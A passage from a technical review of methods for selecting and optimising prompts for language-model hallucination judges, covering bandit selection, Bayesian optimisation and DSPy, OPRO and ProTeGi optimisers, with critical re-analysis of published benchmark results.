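| 8.3% | 10 | 333 | 429 | A |
| 30% | 1 | 174 | 183 | A |

At the original share of 8.3%, B is better if a miss does less harm than four false flags, and A is better if it does more. Balanced accuracy favours A because it gives the 83 bad texts as much total weight as the 917 clean ones, so one miss counts as much as 11 false flags. That weighting may suit a medical chatbot, but it would be odd for a tool that sends every flagged answer to an expensive human reviewer.

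The last row shows that the share of hallucinated texts can also change which prompt is best. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recommends calculating expected cost with the share expected in deployment instead of the share in the test data. This requires no new labels, because the developer can measure recall and the false alarm rate on the existing set and put the expected π into the formula. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image analysis, also notes that weighting the classes equally isn't always desirable.

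Expected cost also suits the selection algorithms better than F1 does. It is an average over texts, so each verdict adds a known amount to a prompt's total. F1 is not an average over texts, and the effect of one more verdict on it depends on all the other verdicts.

### Uniform testing and successive halving

The obvious method is to test every prompt equally often and keep the top scorer. With 16 prompts and 960 calls, each prompt is tested on 60 texts. If a prompt's true accuracy is 80%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 5.2 percentage points. Many of the calls also go to prompts that are clearly bad.

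Successive halving, also called sequential halving, moves those calls to the better prompts:

1. Divide the budget into equal rounds, one for each halving needed to get down to a single prompt. For 16 prompts, that is four rounds of 240 calls.
2. Test all the remaining prompts on the same number of new texts.
3. Drop the half with the lower scores.
4. Repeat until one prompt is left.

| Round | Prompts tested | New texts per prompt | Total texts per prompt | Standard error at 80% accuracy |
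|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 10.3 points |
| 2 | 8 | 30 | 45 | 6.0 points |
| 3 | 4 | 60 | 105 | 3.9 points |
| 4 | 2 | 120 | 225 | 2.7 points |

The last two prompts get 225 texts each, which cuts the standard error from 5.2 to 2.7 points for the same 960 calls.

The main risk is eliminating the best prompt in the first round. Suppose one prompt has a true accuracy of 85% and the other 15 have 80%. If each prompt is tested on 15 texts, the best one has roughly a 30% chance of landing in the lower half and being eliminated. If all the prompts are tested on the same texts and any two give different verdicts on 10% of them, the risk falls to about 20%.

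Halving saves judge calls but not labels. In this example, halving needs 225 labelled texts, while uniform testing needs only 60 because all the prompts can share them. A careful human label often costs far more than a judge call. A developer who already has 225 labelled texts could test all 16 prompts on every text with 3,600 calls, which may be cheap enough to make halving unnecessary.

In experiments by Shi and colleagues, halving helped most when the budget was very small. They selected among 30 prompts with 150 calls, or five per prompt, on 12 tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the models. With GPT-3.5, halving improved accuracy by an average of 15% relative to uniform testing, and a variant that can drop a prompt after any call improved it by 12%. With 30 calls per prompt, all the methods did about equally well. None of the tasks was hallucination detection. Prompts for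 a judge may be closer in quality, and it would then take more calls to tell them apart.

### Confidence bounds

Halving drops prompts on a fixed schedule, even when their scores are close. A more cautious method computes a confidence interval for each prompt's score and drops a prompt only when its interval's upper bound falls below the lower bound of another prompt's interval. Testing stops when one prompt remains.

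This gives a guarantee, but an expensive one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that holds for any score between 0 and 1, gives an interval of

± √( ln(2*K*/δ) / (2*n*) )

for each of *K* prompts after *n* texts, with a total error probability of δ. For 16 prompts, 60 texts and δ = 0.05, that is ±23 points. To separate two prompts that are five points apart, the intervals must shrink to ±2.5 points, which takes about 5,200 texts per prompt. Intervals based on the normal distribution are less conservative but still require more than 2,000. Few developers have that many labels, so in practice they work with a fixed budget and accept that the choice may be wrong.

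The upper confidence bound (UCB) method uses only the upper end of the interval. At each step it tests the prompt with the highest upper bound, which has either scored well or been tested only a few times. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023) compares UCB with Successive Rejects, which drops the single worst prompt after each round. UCB comes from the version of the bandit problem where winnings during play count, so in theory Successive Rejects fits prompt selection better. Shi and colleagues note that UCB nevertheless did best in that paper's tests, but in their own tests halving beat UCB by an average of 5% with GPT-3.5 and 6% with Llama 2.

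### Bayesian optimisation over prompt features

All of these methods treat prompts as unrelated, so a test of one prompt provides no information about the others. But if three prompts with a strict definition have done badly, a fourth with nearly the same definition probably will too. Bayesian optimisation uses such similarities to predict the scores of untested prompts. Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection*, apply it as follows:

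1. Convert each prompt's instruction and few-shot examples into two separate embeddings.
2. Test a few prompts, then fit a model that predicts the error rate of every other prompt and the uncertainty of each prediction. They use a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs have similar results, and a small neural network that learns which differences between embeddings matter.
3. Calculate the expected improvement of each untested prompt, which is the average amount by which it would beat the current best, counting zero if it is worse.
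4. Test the prompt with the highest expected improvement, update the model and repeat.

Step 3 favours prompts whose predicted error rates are uncertain. If the best error rate so far is 20%, a prompt with a predicted error rate of 21% ± 1 has an expected improvement of 0.08 percentage points. A prompt with a predicted error rate of 23% ± 6 has an expected improvement of 1.2 points, so the program tests it first even though its predicted error rate is higher.

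To save calls, Schneider and colleagues combine this with Hyperband, which runs successive halving several times with different numbers of starting prompts. Some runs test many prompts briefly and others test a few thoroughly, which protects against dropping a good prompt too early. They chose among 250 prompts on ten tasks with three language models. On a scale where 0 is the error rate of the best prompt and 1 that of the worst, their method scored 0.150 on test data, successive halving 0.159 and random search 0.214. With a quarter of the budget, its error was 24% lower than successive halving's. With the full budget, the median difference between the two was close to zero for all three models, so the main benefit is speed.

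*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) presents a newer method that also determines when to stop testing. Each candidate has an index, which is higher when the candidate looks promising, when its score is uncertain and when it is cheap to test. The program repeatedly tests the candidate with the highest index on a small batch and updates that index. It stops when the candidate with the highest index has been fully tested. If the developer wants an answer earlier, the program subtracts one standard deviation from each candidate's estimated score and recommends the candidate with the highest result. With the paper's default settings and a large benchmark, this result would be about 0.70 for a prompt that is right on 14 of 15 texts and about 0.82 for one that is right on 194 of 225.

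The method often found a candidate almost as good as the best using 1–2% of the resources needed to test everything, and its stopping rule usually ended the search at 1–10%. Those figures are probably optimistic for judge prompts. The candidates included different language models as well as prompts, so the gaps between them were larger than they would be between prompts alone. The better of the two versions also used a starting estimate based on average scores from the same benchmarks, which a developer wouldn't have in advance.

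### Evidence from language model judges

Few studies appear to test these algorithms directly on hallucination judges. *Beyond Static Bias* (2026) selects among prompting policies for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a task similar to checking a claim against a source. But part of the feedback in its experiment comes from a simulated weak judge, so it tests the selection algorithm more than the prompts. Two larger studies use real judges on other tasks.

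Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, tuned judges that pick the better of two answers. They combined 80 prompts with seven models, four temperatures and the option of judging each pair in both orders, giving 4,480 judge designs. They tested every design on 400 items, then the best 1,200 designs on 1,200 items, and then the best 400 designs on 3,548 items, ranking them by both accuracy and price. This took less than a third of the judgments needed to test every design on every item. The 1/1000 in the title is relative to older evaluation methods that compare rankings of whole models.

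The best large judge from the search agreed with people on 49% of new items, compared with 33% for random guessing among three labels. An existing judge prompt, Arena-Hard, reached 50% with GPT-4o mini but cost two and a half times as much per judgment, so the search reduced cost without improving accuracy. Prompts that worked well for one large model tended to work well for other large models, and the same was true among small models. A developer who switches to a model of a very different size should therefore repeat the selection.

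Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *HPSS*, searched over the parts of a judge prompt. The name stands for Heuristic Prompting Strategy Search. They varied eight factors: the rating scale, the number of few-shot examples, the source of the criteria, the use of a reference answer, the position of any explanation, a list of evaluation steps, questions specific to each item, and the order of the prompt's main parts. With two to six options per factor, there are 12,960 combinations. The search tests only 71 of them:

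1. Start with a published prompt and change one factor at a time. With the original, this makes 21 prompts.
2. Estimate the advantage of each option, meaning how much better it scores than the average option for the same factor.
3. Keep the five best prompts and make new ones from them, usually by changing one factor. Options with a high advantage are more likely to be chosen, as are options with few tests.
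4. About a fifth of the time, jump instead to the untested combination with the highest total advantage.
5. Score each new prompt on the development set, update the advantages and repeat.

The measure of success was the Spearman correlation between the judge's ratings and human ratings, which depends only on their order. Across four tasks (summaries, dialogue, descriptions of data and stories), HPSS improved the correlation by an average of 29.4% relative to the starting prompt. Two of the rated qualities are close to faithfulness. One is the consistency of summaries with their articles, and the other is the groundedness of replies, which in this dataset concerns how well a reply uses a supplied fact. These are the correlations on held-out data:

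| Method | GPT-4o-mini: consistency | GPT-4o-mini: groundedness | Qwen2.5-14B: consistency | Qwen2.5-14B: groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.482 | 0.530 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Published prompt with examples | 0.538 | 0.619 | 0.587 | 0.642 |
| Greedy search over the same factors | 0.516 | 0.668 | 0.530 | 0.776 |
| HPSS without the advantage estimates | not tested | not tested | 0.617 | 0.769 |
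| HPSS | 0.567 | 0.866 | 0.625 | 0.795 |

Most of the gain for Qwen remained when Wen and colleagues removed the advantage estimates and made changes at random. This suggests that a good list of options, tested on enough labelled examples, matters more than a clever rule for searching it. The GPT-4o-mini results come from a single run, and the groundedness scores from only about 180 held-out replies, so small differences in either set of results mean little.

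The best options varied by model. Ten few-shot examples helped GPT-4o-mini on average but hurt Qwen. For both models, a three-point scale did badly, and so did asking the judge to write its own answer before rating the text. Asking for an explanation made little difference on average.

An HPSS search with GPT-4o-mini cost about $8 for one quality on one dataset, and the resulting prompts still beat the hand-written ones with roughly 100 labelled examples. But the correlation that HPSS optimizes ignores the decision threshold, so a developer who uses HPSS for a filter should optimize expected cost instead or choose the threshold separately.

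### Choosing a different prompt for each text

All the methods so far choose a single prompt and use it for every text. An alternative is to choose the prompt based on the input, for example using one for long summaries and another for short answers full of numbers. A contextual bandit learns which prompt to choose by trying different prompts, observing a reward and relating it to features of the input.

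The closest related design is QueryBandits, which Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026) describe in *No One Size Fits All*. It rewrites users' questions so that a model hallucinates less, and it does not detect hallucinations. For each question, the program records 17 yes-or-no features, such as whether the question requires specialist knowledge. It then picks one of five kinds of rewrite: paraphrase, simplify, resolve ambiguity, add detail or define terms. GPT-4o answers the new question, and the program calculates a reward:

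*r* = 0.6 × (judge's verdict) + 0.3 × (text similarity) + 0.1 × (word overlap)

The judge's verdict is 1 if the answer matches a reference and 0 otherwise. The other two terms compare the wording of the answer and the reference.

Across 16 question-answering settings, the best version of the bandit reached an average accuracy of 76.6%, compared with 68.1% without rewriting. Much of that gain may come from something other than matching rewrites to questions, since a bandit that ignored the features still reached 75.6%. No single rewrite averaged more than 68.2%, and choosing the best one for each setting would give only 68.9%. A bandit that ignores the features shouldn't normally beat those figures by so much, because its expected accuracy is a weighted average of the individual rewrites' accuracies. Some other difference between the conditions probably explains part of the gap, so the one-point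 difference between the two bandits is a better estimate of what the features add than the full 8.5-point gain.

How often the prompts disagree limits the possible gain for a hallucination judge. If two prompts give different yes-or-no verdicts on a share *d* of the texts, the better one is right on at least half of those, so a perfect selector can improve on its accuracy by at most *d*/2. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured 4.4% disagreement for Claude Haiku 4.5 on factuality, which limits the gain to 2.2 percentage points. Prompts with different definitions disagree more often, but switching between them would change what counts as a hallucination from one text to the next.

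Per-input selection also makes comparisons between models less fair. If one model writes longer answers and the selector uses a stricter prompt for long texts, that model will appear to hallucinate more even if its answers are equally accurate. A selector that keeps learning after deployment also needs a reward for each verdict, so someone has to keep labelling texts.

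## Searching over instructions and examples together

Selecting from a fixed list works only if the list already contains a good prompt. Other optimisers write their own candidates, and the most widely tested on hallucination judges belong to DSPy, an open-source Python library. A DSPy user declares the judge's inputs and outputs ("document, answer -> verdict"), adds a short instruction and chooses a module, such as one that makes the model reason before it answers. DSPy assembles the prompt from these parts. An optimiser, which older papers call a teleprompter, then changes the instruction, the few-shot examples or both to raise the score on a metric that the user supplies. For a judge, this is usually whether the verdict matches the human label.

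### Choosing examples

The simplest DSPy optimiser puts randomly chosen labelled texts in the prompt. These show the judge the right verdict but no reasoning that leads to it. Bootstrapping adds the reasoning, and DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family* describes how:

1. Run the judge on a training text, after removing that text from the examples in its own prompt so that it can't copy the label.
2. Compare the verdict with the human label.
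3. If they match, keep the text, the judge's reasoning and the verdict as a worked example. Otherwise, discard the attempt.
4. Stop when there are enough worked examples (four by default), and fill the remaining places with plain labelled texts, up to 16 examples in all.

The user can have a stronger model write the worked examples, but the filter still checks only the verdict. On a yes-or-no task, a model that guesses will be right half the time, and when it is, its bad reasoning goes into the prompt as an example to follow. The filter also favours texts the judge already gets right, so the hardest cases seldom become worked examples.

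Random search repeats the bootstrapping with the training texts in different orders and with different numbers of examples. It scores each resulting prompt on a validation set and keeps the best. The candidates always include a prompt with no examples and one with only plain labelled texts, so the search can select one of these if bootstrapping doesn't help. If the user supplies no validation set, DSPy scores the candidates on the training set, where some texts also appear in the prompt with their labels. With 16 examples and 50 training texts, about a third do.

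The nearest-neighbour optimiser builds a different prompt for each new text when the text arrives. It finds the labelled texts with the most similar embeddings, bootstraps examples from them and then prompts the judge for a verdict. Every verdict therefore takes more computation.

### Writing instructions

COPRO (Cooperative Prompt Optimization) changes the instruction and leaves the examples alone. DSPy's source code shows a simple loop:

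1. Give a language model the starting instruction and ask for nine rewrites.
2. Score the original and the rewrites on the whole training set.
3. Show the model the best instructions so far with their scores, and ask for ten more.
4. Score those, repeat step 3 once more, and return the highest scorer.

With these default settings, COPRO tests 30 instructions, which takes 22,500 judge calls on 750 training texts. The original instruction is among the candidates, so COPRO returns it if no rewrite scores higher.

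MIPROv2 searches over instructions and examples together. According to DSPy, it works in three stages:

1. Bootstrap several sets of examples.
2. Have a language model write several instructions. The model sees a summary of the training data, a summary of the program's code, some of the bootstrapped examples and a random tip such as "be concise".
3. Try combinations of one instruction and one set of examples. Each trial scores a combination on a small batch (35 texts by default) and updates a statistical model that predicts which combinations will do well. This is Bayesian optimisation again, now over pairs. Every few trials, MIPROv2 scores the combination with the best average on the full validation set, and at the end it returns the best of those.

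The full checks are important because batch scores are noisy. At 80% accuracy, a score on 35 texts has a standard error of 6.8 percentage points.

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, the first version of MIPROv2. MIPRO beat other optimisers on five of seven varied programs running on Llama 3 8B, by up to 13% in accuracy. DSPy's documentation recommends at least 200 examples for runs of 40 or more trials, and estimates that a typical simple run costs about $2 and takes about ten minutes. Ragas, a library for evaluating language model applications, uses MIPROv2 to tune the prompts of its own metrics.

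### A comparison on HaluBench

*A Comparative Study of DSPy Teleprompter Algorithms* (Sarmah, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024), from the investment company BlackRock, is an early direct comparison of these optimisers on hallucination detection. The researchers had GPT-4o judge texts from HaluBench at temperature zero. They removed items with answers of three tokens or fewer and drew 1,500 of the remaining 9,616, keeping the proportions of the six source datasets and the two labels. The optimisers used 750 of these items for training and 375 for validation, and the other 375 were the test set.

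The original prompt asked whether the answer was faithful to the document, and specified that it must not add to or contradict it. Sarmah and colleagues left out the questions, which may have made some items impossible to judge. For example, if a document names both a film's director and its producer, the producer's name is faithful to the document but wrong as an answer to "Who directed it?".

These are the results on the test set:

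| Prompt | What the optimiser changed | Accuracy | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | – | 80.9% | 0.809 | 0.802 |
| DSPy prompt with chain of thought | nothing | 82.1% | 0.792 | 0.227 |
| Bootstrapping, one pass | examples | 81.6% | 0.760 | 0.389 |
| Bootstrapping with random search | examples | 84.0% | 0.816 | 0.812 |
| Bootstrapping with Optuna, a search library | examples | 85.6% | 0.805 | 0.801 |
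| Nearest neighbours | examples | 83.5% | 0.775 | 0.388 |
| COPRO | instruction | 82.1% | 0.792 | 0.227 |
| MIPROv2 | both | 85.9% | 0.819 | 0.408 |

MIPROv2 had the highest accuracy. It got about 19 more of the 375 items right than the original prompt, a gain of five points, and 14 more than the unoptimised chain-of-thought prompt. Chance is unlikely to explain the gain over the original prompt if the two prompts disagreed on 40 items, but it plausibly could if they disagreed on 100. Sarmah and colleagues don't report the number of disagreements, which a paired test needs. The order of the optimisers is even less certain, since MIPROv2 beat the Optuna search by a single item.

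The other columns give more reason for doubt. Micro F1, which pools the verdicts on both classes, equals accuracy when every text has one label and gets one verdict. The two figures match for the original prompt, but micro F1 is lower than accuracy for every DSPy prompt. Measured by micro F1, MIPROv2 gains only one point, from 0.809 to 0.819, or about four items.

A macro F1 of 0.227 is too low to result from difficulty with the rarer class, which is how Sarmah and colleagues explain low macro F1. With two labels and 79% of verdicts correct, macro F1 can't fall below 0.44, the value for a judge that gives every text the same verdict. Malformed labels are a more likely cause, although this is an inference from the numbers. If a judge sometimes writes "PASS." instead of "PASS", a scoring program may average in the variant as an extra class with an F1 of zero. Two real classes with an average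 F1 of 0.793 and five extra classes at zero give 2 × 0.793 / 7 = 0.227. For MIPROv2, two real classes averaging 0.816 and two extra classes at zero give 0.408.

Malformed labels may also explain part of the gap between accuracy and micro F1, if one scoring program accepted more of them than the other. They can't explain all of it, because the Optuna search has a normal macro F1 but still has a gap of about 19 items. MIPROv2 improved on the original prompt by either one point or five, depending on which column is right.

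### Results by source

The micro F1 figures for each source dataset correspond to whole numbers of correct verdicts, so it is possible to reconstruct the counts:

| Source | Test items | Original prompt | Chain of thought, not optimised | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 252 | 200 of 249 | 201 | 202 |
| PubMedQA | 39 | 32 | 33 | 36 |
| RAGTruth | 35 | 32 | 28 | 29 |
| CovidQA | 31 | 30 | 25 | 28 |
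| DROP | 12 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| FinanceBench | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 375 | 301 of 372 | 297 | 307 |

The original prompt's figures fit 372 items rather than 375, which suggests that three verdicts are missing.

HaluEval makes up two thirds of the test set, and MIPROv2 barely changed the result there. The gains came mainly from PubMedQA and DROP, with four more correct verdicts on each. Sarmah and colleagues say that optimisation helped most on structured datasets such as CovidQA and PubMedQA, but MIPROv2's prompt did slightly worse than the original on CovidQA. The FinanceBench score is based on six items, so one verdict changes it by 17 points.

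On RAGTruth, weighted F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size) fell from 0.917 to 0.836. That is a loss of only three items in 35, though a real decline would be serious because RAGTruth contains natural hallucinations. The optimiser probably didn't cause the loss, because the unoptimised chain-of-thought prompt had already lost four items and MIPROv2 recovered one. On CovidQA, the unoptimised prompt lost five items and MIPROv2 recovered three. The switch to DSPy's prompt format or to its chain of thought seems to have hurt performance on these two sources.

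Sarmah and colleagues suspect that the optimisers picked examples from sources where GPT-4o already did well, and propose drawing examples from every source in proportion. Their results can't confirm this suspicion because there were so few items from the smaller sources.

COPRO's result is weak evidence about whether rewriting instructions helps. Its scores match those of the unoptimised chain-of-thought prompt on every source except FinanceBench, so it probably returned the original instruction. Sarmah and colleagues ran it at temperature zero instead of the default 1.4. At zero, a model asked for several rewrites will produce nearly the same one each time, so there is almost nothing to search. They also ran MIPROv2 at temperature zero, with three instructions and three sets of examples, which gives nine combinations.

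### Hallucinated code and the choice of metric

In *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025) found that the metric can matter as much as the optimiser for a judge of computer code. They started with correct solutions to data analysis questions in Pandas, a Python library, and had GPT-4o-mini write faulty versions with unreachable code, syntax errors, logical errors or failures on unusual inputs. The judge had to decide whether a piece of code was hallucinated, which here meant having any of these faults.

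A detailed prompt, which listed types of mistake and asked for reasoning, served as the starting point for random search over examples. Lemos and colleagues ran the search once with exact match as the metric, which rewards every correct verdict, and once with recall. These are GPT-4o-mini's results:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 64.0% | 58.4% | 100% |
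| Optimised for recall | 70.0% | 63.7% | 96.0% |
| Optimised for exact match | 82.0% | 75.5% | 94.6% |

The starting prompt already caught every hallucination, so recall couldn't improve, but it also raised many false alarms. The reported figures fit a test set of 25 faulty and 25 correct pieces of code, run three times. On that assumption, the judge flagged 72% of the correct code with the starting prompt. Because recall doesn't penalise false alarms, optimising for it still left the rate at about 56%. Optimising for exact match reduced it to about 31%.

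Llama 3.1 70B had the opposite weakness. With its starting prompt, it caught only 70.6% of the hallucinations. Optimising for recall raised this to 85.6% and increased F1 from 75.6% to 83.3%, while optimising for exact match gave a smaller improvement. A developer therefore needs to know which error the judge tends to make before choosing a metric, or use expected cost as the metric.

These gains are also uncertain. If the test set had 50 items, going from 64% to 82% means nine more correct verdicts, and the 95% confidence interval for the 82% score runs from about 69% to 90%.

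### A baseline below chance

Lemos and colleagues also had MIPROv2 rewrite a basic instruction that asked GPT-4o-mini whether the code was hallucinated. Without any examples, accuracy rose from 37.3% to 74.0%, the largest gain in the study, but the starting accuracy was oddly low. Random guessing would score about 50%, because there were equal numbers of faulty and correct items. With the original instruction, the judge flagged 35% of the faulty code and about 60% of the correct code.

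A coin toss would do this badly on 50 items about one time in twenty, so the result may be bad luck. Otherwise, the judge detected a real difference between the two kinds of code but drew the wrong conclusion from it. This could happen in at least two ways. The labels may have been reversed, as they were for one wording in the early version of JudgeSense. Or the judge may have favored the faulty code because GPT-4o-mini had written it, over correct solutions that came from elsewhere.

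In either case, reversing every verdict would have given 62.7% without any optimisation, close to the detailed prompt's 64.0%. Measured from 62.7%, the new instruction gained 11 points instead of 37. Because one model wrote all the faulty code, an optimised prompt could also succeed partly by helping the judge recognise that model's style. If a judge scores well below 50% on balanced data, developers should read some of its errors before running an optimiser.

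The DSPy team told Lemos and colleagues that an optimised instruction may work less well outside the library, because DSPy adds its own formatting around it. A developer who copies only the instruction into another program should test it again there.

### Marking the hallucinated words

*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from the University of California, Santa Cruz used MIPROv2 to improve a system that marks hallucinated words, in the Mu-SHROOM competition. The system searches the web for information about the question, a language model lists the parts of the answer that this information doesn't support, and a program finds those parts in the text. MIPROv2 rewrote the instruction and chose the examples for the second of these three steps. The team ran it through DSPy with two-fold cross-validation, in which each half of the validation data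 tests a prompt optimised on the other half.

The competition used intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of characters that both the system and the human annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. On the English test set, optimisation raised GPT-4o's IoU from 0.55 to 0.60 or 0.61 with three of the four target metrics the team tried, and to 0.57 with the fourth.

IoU rose in nine of the 14 languages, fell in four and stayed the same in one, and the average rose from 0.58 to 0.61. DeepSeek-R1 also averaged 0.61 without any optimisation, so switching to that model would have helped about as much. The second competition measure, the correlation between the system's markings and the share of annotators who marked each part, improved in 13 languages and rose from 0.52 to 0.59 on average.

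Giving GPT-4o-mini information retrieved by web search raised its English IoU from 0.44 to 0.56, about twice the gain from optimising GPT-4o's prompt. Rewording a prompt cannot supply facts that the judge lacks. The labels also limit how much any optimiser can achieve on this task. When team members marked the English validation set themselves, their average IoU with the official labels was only 0.43.

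The system had the best average rank across the languages. Huang and colleagues describe prompt optimisation as an addition to the retrieval pipeline, so the ranking can't be attributed to MIPROv2 alone.

### Newer evidence

No one appears to have repeated the HaluBench comparison with the leading models of 2026. The closest recent test is in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026), which covers chatbot replies to mental health questions. The hallucinations include invented drugs and statistics, and chatbots' claims to be licensed professionals.

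Fifty iterations of MIPRO raised F1 from 0.400 to 0.453. Recall rose from 28% to 33%, and precision stayed at 80%. A small classifier that used only text statistics, such as reply length and the number of hedging words, had an F1 of 0.661. Hussain and colleagues conclude that prompt engineering alone can't match features designed with clinical experts.

The F1 scores overstate the classifier's advantage, however. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 30% of the texts in the MIPRO test were hallucinated, compared with half in the classifier's test, and a higher share makes a high F1 easier to reach. The detectors' thresholds also differed widely. By the same arithmetic, the optimised judge flagged about 4% of clean texts and the classifier about 29%. That gives a rough d′ of 1.4 for the judge and 0.9 for the classifier, so the judge may have been better at telling hallucinated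 texts from clean ones. But it flagged far too few of the hallucinated texts, and a lower threshold might have helped more than another 50 iterations.

DSPy has also added optimisers since these experiments. Manning's *Optimizing prompt instructions*, a chapter of a book on DSPy, reports that two of them, SIMBA and GEPA, are now generally considered the strongest. The developers of TruLens, another evaluation library, found that the standard DSPy optimisers didn't help their judge.

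### What examples and instructions each contribute

In the HaluBench comparison, searching over examples alone worked about as well as searching over both instructions and examples. The Optuna search over examples got 321 items right, and MIPROv2, which searches over both, got 322. COPRO, which changes only the instruction, made no difference. These results are weak evidence that examples matter more than instructions, because the instruction searches ran at temperature zero and explored few alternatives.

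Lemos and colleagues compared the two more directly on a related task, judging whether a prompt contains contradictory instructions. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 64.0% when MIPROv2 changed only the instruction, and to 61.5% when it also added examples. The test set had 13 prompts, each run three times, so the two versions differ by one verdict in 39. As with definitions of hallucination, the most useful information came from people who knew what the labels meant. Accuracy was highest, at 76.9%, when the researchers gave the optimiser explicit rules, for example that any mismatch between the examples and the required format counts as a contradiction.

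Examples can sometimes convey such a convention without stating it. Hussain and colleagues found that GPT-5's F1 on a public set of mental health conversations rose steadily from 0.230 with no labelled examples to 0.516 with eight. GPT-4o improved from 0.093 to 0.290 on the same data, but only from 0.126 to 0.148 on the researchers' own dataset. Half the texts in the public set were hallucinated, so an F1 of 0.230 means GPT-5 missed most of the hallucinations when it had no examples. The examples may have worked mainly by lowering its threshold for labelling a text as hallucinated.

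Examples can also move a judge's threshold in the wrong direction. With its starting prompt for Pandas code, GPT-4o-mini judged all the faulty code correctly but only 28% of the correct code. Bootstrapping keeps only the examples the judge gets right, so if it draws equally from both kinds, 100 of every 128 worked examples will show a hallucination. These could reinforce the judge's tendency to flag correct code. Plain labelled examples reduce the imbalance, and a developer can check the proportions before using the prompt.

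Examples also cost more to run than instructions. If each example contains a 500-token document, 16 of them add 8,000 tokens to every call, while a better instruction might add 100. The DSPy optimiser InferRules offers a compromise by having a model write general rules from the worked examples and append them to the instruction. The developer can then read the rules and delete any that contradict the intended definition of hallucination.

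## Letting a language model rewrite the prompt from feedback

MIPROv2 writes all its instructions before it tests any of them, so the judge's mistakes can't influence the wording. Other optimisers give a language model feedback on earlier prompts and have it write the next one. The feedback can be a list of scores, a written criticism of the errors, or a record of the judge's reasoning. The best-known optimisers of this kind are OPRO, ProTeGi, TextGrad and GEPA.

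### Past prompts and their scores

OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) uses the simplest feedback. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, describe this procedure:

1. Score a starting instruction on labelled training examples.
2. Show a language model the best 20 instructions so far with their scores, from lowest to highest, and three training examples.
3. Ask the model eight times for a new instruction that scores higher.
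4. Score the new instructions, add them to the list and repeat, for up to 200 steps.

COPRO works in much the same way but stops after three rounds.

Generating instructions step by step worked better than generating them all at once. When Yang and colleagues asked for 50 instructions at once to help a model solve school maths problems, none beat the starting instruction, which scored 64.4% on the training examples. The step-by-step version found one that scored 78.2% within six steps. When randomness was low (a temperature of 0 or 0.5), the model often repeated the same instruction for tens of steps. This supports the suspicion that COPRO achieved nothing on HaluBench because Sarmah and colleagues ran it at temperature zero.

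Scores alone can be a poor guide to what makes a prompt good. With the older model PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step" gave 71.8% accuracy and "Let's solve the problem together" gave 60.5%, but an instruction that combined the two gave only 49.4%. Accuracy was also often 5 to 20 percentage points higher on the training examples than on the test examples.

Kobs, Pfister and Hotho (2024), in *Pollice Verso at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, used OPRO to optimise prompts for hallucination judges in the SHROOM competition. GPT-3.5 wrote prompts for five open models with at most 7 billion parameters. Its input included the best earlier prompts and three texts that the judge had misclassified. With the best new prompt, Zephyr 3B judged whether a sentence was "directly supported" by the context, where the organisers' prompt had only "supported".

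On the track where the organisers didn't reveal which model had written each text, the new prompt raised Zephyr 3B's accuracy from 75.6% to 78.3%. The team's final system reached 80.3%, 10.6 points above the organisers' baseline, but only about a quarter of that gain came from the new prompt. Replacing the baseline's model and reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the first word added 5.9 points, and combining five judges added the last two.

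The choice among the new prompts was partly luck. The five best prompts for Zephyr 3B scored either 71.4% or 69.4% during the search. These scores would match 35 and 34 correct verdicts on 49 texts. If the set was that size, the best prompt got only one more verdict right than the fifth.

### Written criticism of the errors

Yang and colleagues also tried showing the model the judged errors instead of random examples, but the results were similar. They suspect that the model couldn't work out the cause of a mistake from the error alone. ProTeGi, the method in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, makes the diagnosis a separate step:

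1. Run the current prompt on a batch of 64 labelled texts and collect the errors.
2. Show a language model the prompt and four of the errors, and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have failed.
3. For each reason, have the model rewrite the prompt to fix the problem.
4. Ask for two paraphrases of each rewrite.
5. Test a random eight of the new prompts with a bandit algorithm and keep the best.
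6. Repeat with the survivors, for six steps in all.

ProTeGi uses beam search, keeping four prompts at each step. Keeping only one gave worse results. On Liar, a set of political statements that the model had to classify as true or false, F1 was 0.67 with four prompts and 0.63 with one.

Here is one round with an invented hallucination judge. Its prompt is "Does the answer contain a hallucination? Reply Yes or No." The source reports that a museum sold 200 tickets on Saturday and 300 on Sunday, and the answer gives a total of 500 for the weekend. People labelled the answer faithful, but the judge replied "Yes" because the number 500 isn't in the source. The language model suggests two reasons, and each leads to a rewrite:

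| Criticism | Rewritten prompt | Correct verdicts on 40 texts |
|---|---|---|
| none (starting prompt) | – | 31 |
| It is unclear whether facts that follow from the source count as supported. | "Reply Yes only if the answer contains something the source neither states nor implies." | 34 |
| The judge is too strict about numbers. | "Reply Yes if the answer contains a hallucination, but ignore differences in numbers." | 29 |

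Both rewrites correct the museum error. But a judge told to ignore numbers would also pass an answer that claimed 900 tickets. This flaw would lower the judge's score only if some of the 40 texts contain wrong numbers. Even then, a lead of three verdicts could be due to chance.

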